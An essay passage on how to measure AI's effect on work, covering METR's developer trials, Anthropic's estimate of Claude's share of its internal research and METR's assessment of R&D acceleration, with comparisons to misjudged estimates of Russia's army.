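The slowdown finding did not cover all programmers. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that those with AI were about 21% faster. They warned that the effect might not hold for other tools or at other times. Becker and colleagues also said their result did not rule out gains from later models, even in the same setting. METR (2025) thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

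METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported estimates for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

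In the second trial, AI appeared to save time, but the confidence intervals for both estimates include no change. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

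Holding back even a few such tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 4% on nine tasks in ten and by 90% on the tenth. Over all ten tasks, it saves about 13% of the time. If the developers never submit the tenth, the trial's measured saving will be only 4%.

METR concluded from its second trial that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, which is good reason to stop treating the 19% slowdown as current. But METR considered its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It had also become hard to time the work, because developers using several AI agents often did something else while they waited.

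METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, because speed alone can mislead. Someone might spend an hour using AI to build a data display that would otherwise have taken days, but that they wouldn't have bothered to make without AI. Asking about value is better, but the answers still depend on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial.

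### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of its research

The same problem affects measurements inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic explained its aims in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method.

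Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI leads a piece of work if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

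A scale with a few broad levels can make steady progress look sudden. If Claude was just below the "leads" level in many kinds of work in February, a modest improvement could have brought it to that level in all of them by August. If every category counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of the 378 categories, up from fewer than four. The same scale would show no change while Claude improved within a level.

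The ratings also came from Anthropic's own model. An AI judge had accepted two to three times as much freelance work as human evaluators did, so the 26% may be too high. A bias of that size could not explain a rise from under 1% unless the ratings had also become much more lenient over time. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not measure how much faster the research goes. Kwa (2026), one of the researchers behind the time-horizon method, tried to estimate this from Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model Kwa tried. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

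METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about the results of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

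The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, so real usefulness may have grown more slowly than the index. Outsiders also cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

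### When scores and usefulness both change

A measurement of the gap between a model's test score and its usefulness describes only the time it was made, because both change. While models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than eightfold and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks.

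Changes in the gap can therefore be misleading. A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so usefulness may appear to catch up only because the score has stopped rising. Time horizons have no ceiling and can create the opposite impression. Suppose METR's measured time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the length of the jobs that a company can safely give a model doubles every six months. After a year, the company can delegate jobs four times as long, but the measured horizon is ten times as long. The gap has grown by a factor of 2.5, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI is becoming less practical.

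The same applies to an army. Russia's troop numbers in Ukraine more than tripled after the invasion and its defence improved, but its attacks slowed. CSIS calculates that Russian troops advanced 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day in the opening phase of 2022, but 50 to 90 in their main offensives of 2026. A correction factor based on the attack on Kyiv, such as "count each Russian battalion as half", would have been wrong for Russia's defence in 2023 and probably for its attacks in 2026 too.

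### How fast armies and AI systems change

Armies usually improve slowly because they have to find, train and equip people. About nine months passed between Russia's call-up and its successful defence in the south, and ISW expects the army to keep rebuilding through 2030. An army can get worse much faster. Kofman writes that Russia lost a significant share of its better soldiers and equipment in the first few weeks of the invasion.

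AI developers can release a new model to all their customers on the same day and bring back the old one if the new one is worse. Epoch AI found that progress on its index of AI capabilities nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, before the acceleration that METR studied at Anthropic. Even abilities that seem hard to train can change within months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

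Evidence about AI therefore goes out of date much sooner. OpenAI's o3 came out during METR's first developer trial, and recent models have a time horizon about 22 times as long, although METR measured o3 and the newer models on different tasks. At the end of 2026, someone who quotes the 19% slowdown from that trial is describing tools that few programmers still use.

AI models change faster than the people and organisations that use them. A hospital may need years to approve a new system and train its staff, so a study of how doctors work with AI may stay relevant longer than a study of what the AI can do. Better technology does not guarantee that results will keep improving against an opponent, as Russia's experience in 2026 shows.

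### What each error costs

Overrating Russia may have delayed weapons for Ukraine, although Renz says this is hard to verify. Underrating it also does harm. A commander who expects weak defenders may send soldiers into minefields without enough support, and NATO countries may put off preparations that take years.

In everyday uses, overrating or underrating AI usually does little harm. A software company that overrates a coding tool loses some working time and can cancel its subscription, while one that underrates it misses a saving until it tries again. Errors do more harm when a decision is hard to reverse. For example, a company that dismisses its translators because of a benchmark score may be unable to rehire them.

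Continuing progress in AI also affects how long each error lasts. A forecast that overrates today's models may be accurate for next year's, while an underestimate that nobody revises becomes more wrong every month. Overrating AI can still do harm, because a hospital has to treat its patients with the models available now. Russia's army did not improve steadily, but declined in 2022, recovered in 2023 and was losing ground again by spring 2026.

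Underrating an AI's dangerous abilities is probably a worse mistake than overrating them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that acts on such a warning too soon may pay for precautions a few months early and delay some useful work, but if it acts too late, the next model may be in use before the precautions are ready.

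The right estimate therefore depends on the decision. NATO planners and governments considering aid to Ukraine needed different estimates of the same Russian army. Similarly, a regulator deciding how soon to require safeguards has reason to assume that a model's ability is near the top of the plausible range, while a hospital deciding whether to let the same model advise patients unsupervised should assume that it is near the bottom.
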